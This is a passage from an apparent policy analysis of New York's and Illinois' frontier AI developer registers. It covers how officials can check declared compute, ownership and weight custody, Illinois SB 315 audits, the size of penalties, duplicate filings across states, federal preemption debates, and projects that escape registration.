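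This formula doesn't work for Model M's post-training, because reinforcement learning has no fixed set of tokens. But at the pace of the first run, the declared 4 × 10^25 operations would take another 50 days on the same cluster. The official can ask whether Company A rented the cluster for at least 140 days in total.

The office needs outside records to check the ownership list. If an investor reportedly paid $2 billion for new shares in a company then worth $30 billion, that investor owns about 6.7% and should be on the list. Public records often don't name a private company's shareholders, so the office may have to ask for the company's share register. Illinois asks the same ownership questions as New York, so the two states can compare answers.

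To check custody, the official can compare the declared copies with Company A's hosting contracts. Nine copies of 800 gigabytes each take up 7.2 terabytes. The cloud provider can't identify encrypted files, but it can confirm how much storage Company A rents and in which buildings. A contract for less than 7.2 terabytes would show an error, but a larger one proves little, since Company A also stores checkpoints and other data. A contract with a hosting company that isn't in the entry would be a more serious warning.

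Dates are worth checking too, because a model can't have generated synthetic data before it existed, and an officer can't have approved a halt rehearsal before taking the job.

These checks catch careless mistakes more easily than deliberate lies. Suppose Company A halved its declared data to 15 trillion tokens and its declared compute for the first run to 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The two figures would still agree, and the total of 7.6 × 10^25 would put Model M below New York's threshold. To discover the lie, the official would need a record that Company A doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's bill showing 90 days of training instead of 45. The registry law should therefore let the office question cloud providers directly.

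### What needs an auditor

Somebody has to visit Company A to check whether its scans for stray copies run, whether two people approve each transfer, and whether the filtering log matches the programs that did the filtering. An auditor could also watch a halt rehearsal. Registry staff could do this work, but a small office may lack the technical skills. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will work with the state office to review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers.

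Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

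The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read those documents on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, so the auditor may be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year.

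The report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls. It must also assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", a phrase also used in California's vetoed SB 1047. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state also gets a redacted copy, so officials may not see the auditor's most serious concerns.

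The audit covers only section 10 of the Act, which deals with the safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. The statute limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", although Latham & Watkins describes it as testing compliance with "the Act's requirements". The disclosure statement is in section 18, so the auditor has no duty to check it. For Model M, an Illinois auditor would look at Company A's security for unreleased weights and at the officer's authority, but not at the provenance statement.

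It may also be hard to find enough auditors. Latham & Watkins expects traditional auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers to lack audit experience or the required independence. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have gone further by requiring audits by licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

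Illinois could extend its audit to the registry entry at little extra cost, since the auditor will already be inside the company. Each year the auditor could trace a sample of training documents, recount the stored copies of the model weights and confirm that the named officer can order a halt.

### A thousand dollars a day

Under section 1428, New York's office can impose a civil penalty, after notice and a hearing, of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information. It can also collect unpaid fees. Illinois has the same daily penalty.

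A full year of daily fines would total $365,000. That is 0.073% of the $500 million in revenue above which a developer has to register, and the share is smaller for bigger companies. Model M brings in $12 million a day, so about seven seconds of its sales would cover each day's fine.

The attorney general can sue for separate, larger penalties when a large developer doesn't publish or transmit a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity.

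It isn't settled whether a missing disclosure statement counts as a document the developer failed to "transmit". The law firm Wiley reads the clause as including it. That is the better reading because the fines in section 1428 are "in addition to any other penalty", although a developer might argue that the section has its own penalty and uses the word "filed". A developer that didn't file for a year could owe up to $1.365 million for a first violation. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the duty to register.

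| Penalty | Who imposes it | Maximum for a company with $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, daily fine | Registry office | $365,000 for one year |
| New York, civil penalty | Court, at the attorney general's request | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At Model M's rate of sales, Company A earns about $4.4 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of that, would be $131 million, which is 360 times a full year of New York's daily fines. The Commission could impose much less.

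New York's fine may be enough for a developer that has forgotten to file, because filing costs less than paying it. It won't deter a company that is hiding a hostile investor. The size of a fine also doesn't matter much if officials don't impose it, as happened with the American clinical trials database. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review, which makes action somewhat more likely.

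A better penalty would rise with revenue and distinguish mistakes from lies. A developer that finds and corrects its own error within 30 days should pay nothing. The law could set a daily fine of 0.01% of annual revenue for a deliberate false statement. Company A's fine would be about $438,000 a day and would reach the EU's 3% after 300 days.

### Filing the same facts twice

From 1 January 2027, Company A has to file nearly the same form in New York and Illinois. Illinois requires renewal every year and New York every two years, and both charge developers a share of the state's costs. The EU also requires a separate notification.

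Filing in more than one state is a small burden for now, because a developer can copy most of its New York answers into the Illinois form and change the list of local offices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a national standard in practice.

The burden would grow if more states created registers. A funding round that pushed an investor past 5% would require two amendments today, but 15 if 15 states had registers. Security is the greater concern. If all 15 states asked for Model M's custody record, 15 offices would have it, and a thief could choose the one with the weakest protection.

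New York and Illinois could reduce both problems by agreeing on one form and accepting each other's filings. Neither law currently provides for this. New York lets a developer use an equivalent federal rule only for incident reports, and the developer must still send the state a copy. Illinois may treat compliance with a designated federal law as compliance with its own Act, but no federal law yet meets its conditions, which include independent audits.

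### Washington and the states

One federal register would remove the duplication, but Congress has not agreed on whether it should replace state rules. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't cancel any state law, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), which lists the RAISE Act among the laws it might affect. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

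Proposals in Congress have since become more favourable to state AI laws. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, would bar "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two, published a summary of a revised bill that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The full text had not appeared by 29 November.

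*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states and warns that conflicting rules cost small businesses most. That warning has little force against New York's register, which exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and a frontier register mostly concerns those risks.

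Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, so a law that keeps stronger state rules would probably need President Trump's signature. As of early December, no federal statute overrides New York's register, so developers should plan to file by 1 January.

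If Congress creates a federal register, it should include the fields on weight custody and training data, and the states should get that information from it. New York could still require more, but somebody would have to decide whether a longer form is "more protective", since extra questions about where weights are kept could make the weights easier to steal.

### Projects that never file

A register contains only the projects that developers declare. The Illinois law defines a person as an individual, a business or another "nongovernmental organization", which appears to leave out government laboratories. A foreign company that trains and uses a model entirely abroad has no duty to file in any American state. If it publishes the weights, people in New York can run the model without becoming its developer. New York would also struggle to collect fines from a foreign company that falls under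 its law but has no American assets.

Undeclared projects inside the country are easier to find. Model M's cluster has a peak capacity of 2.3 × 10^19 operations a second, which takes about 11,500 chips if each can do 2 × 10^15. The companies that supply the chips, buildings and electricity will know about an order of that size. The office could compare large orders with the list of registered developers, but it couldn't tell from an order alone whether the buyer was training one frontier model or running many small ones.

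Employees may be a better source. SB 315 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the Act, including by failing to file. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. But the law's public records exemption for employees' reports refers to section 30, while the protections are in section 20. Illinois should correct the reference before an employee relies on the exemption.

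The office has none of these powers abroad. It can't demand a foreign cloud provider's bills or protect a foreign employee, and a government running a secret project would have no reason to answer its inquiries. To learn about foreign models, it would have to rely on intelligence agencies or on agreements that let countries check one another's computing. Officials should therefore never treat the number of entries in a national register as the number of frontier models in the world.
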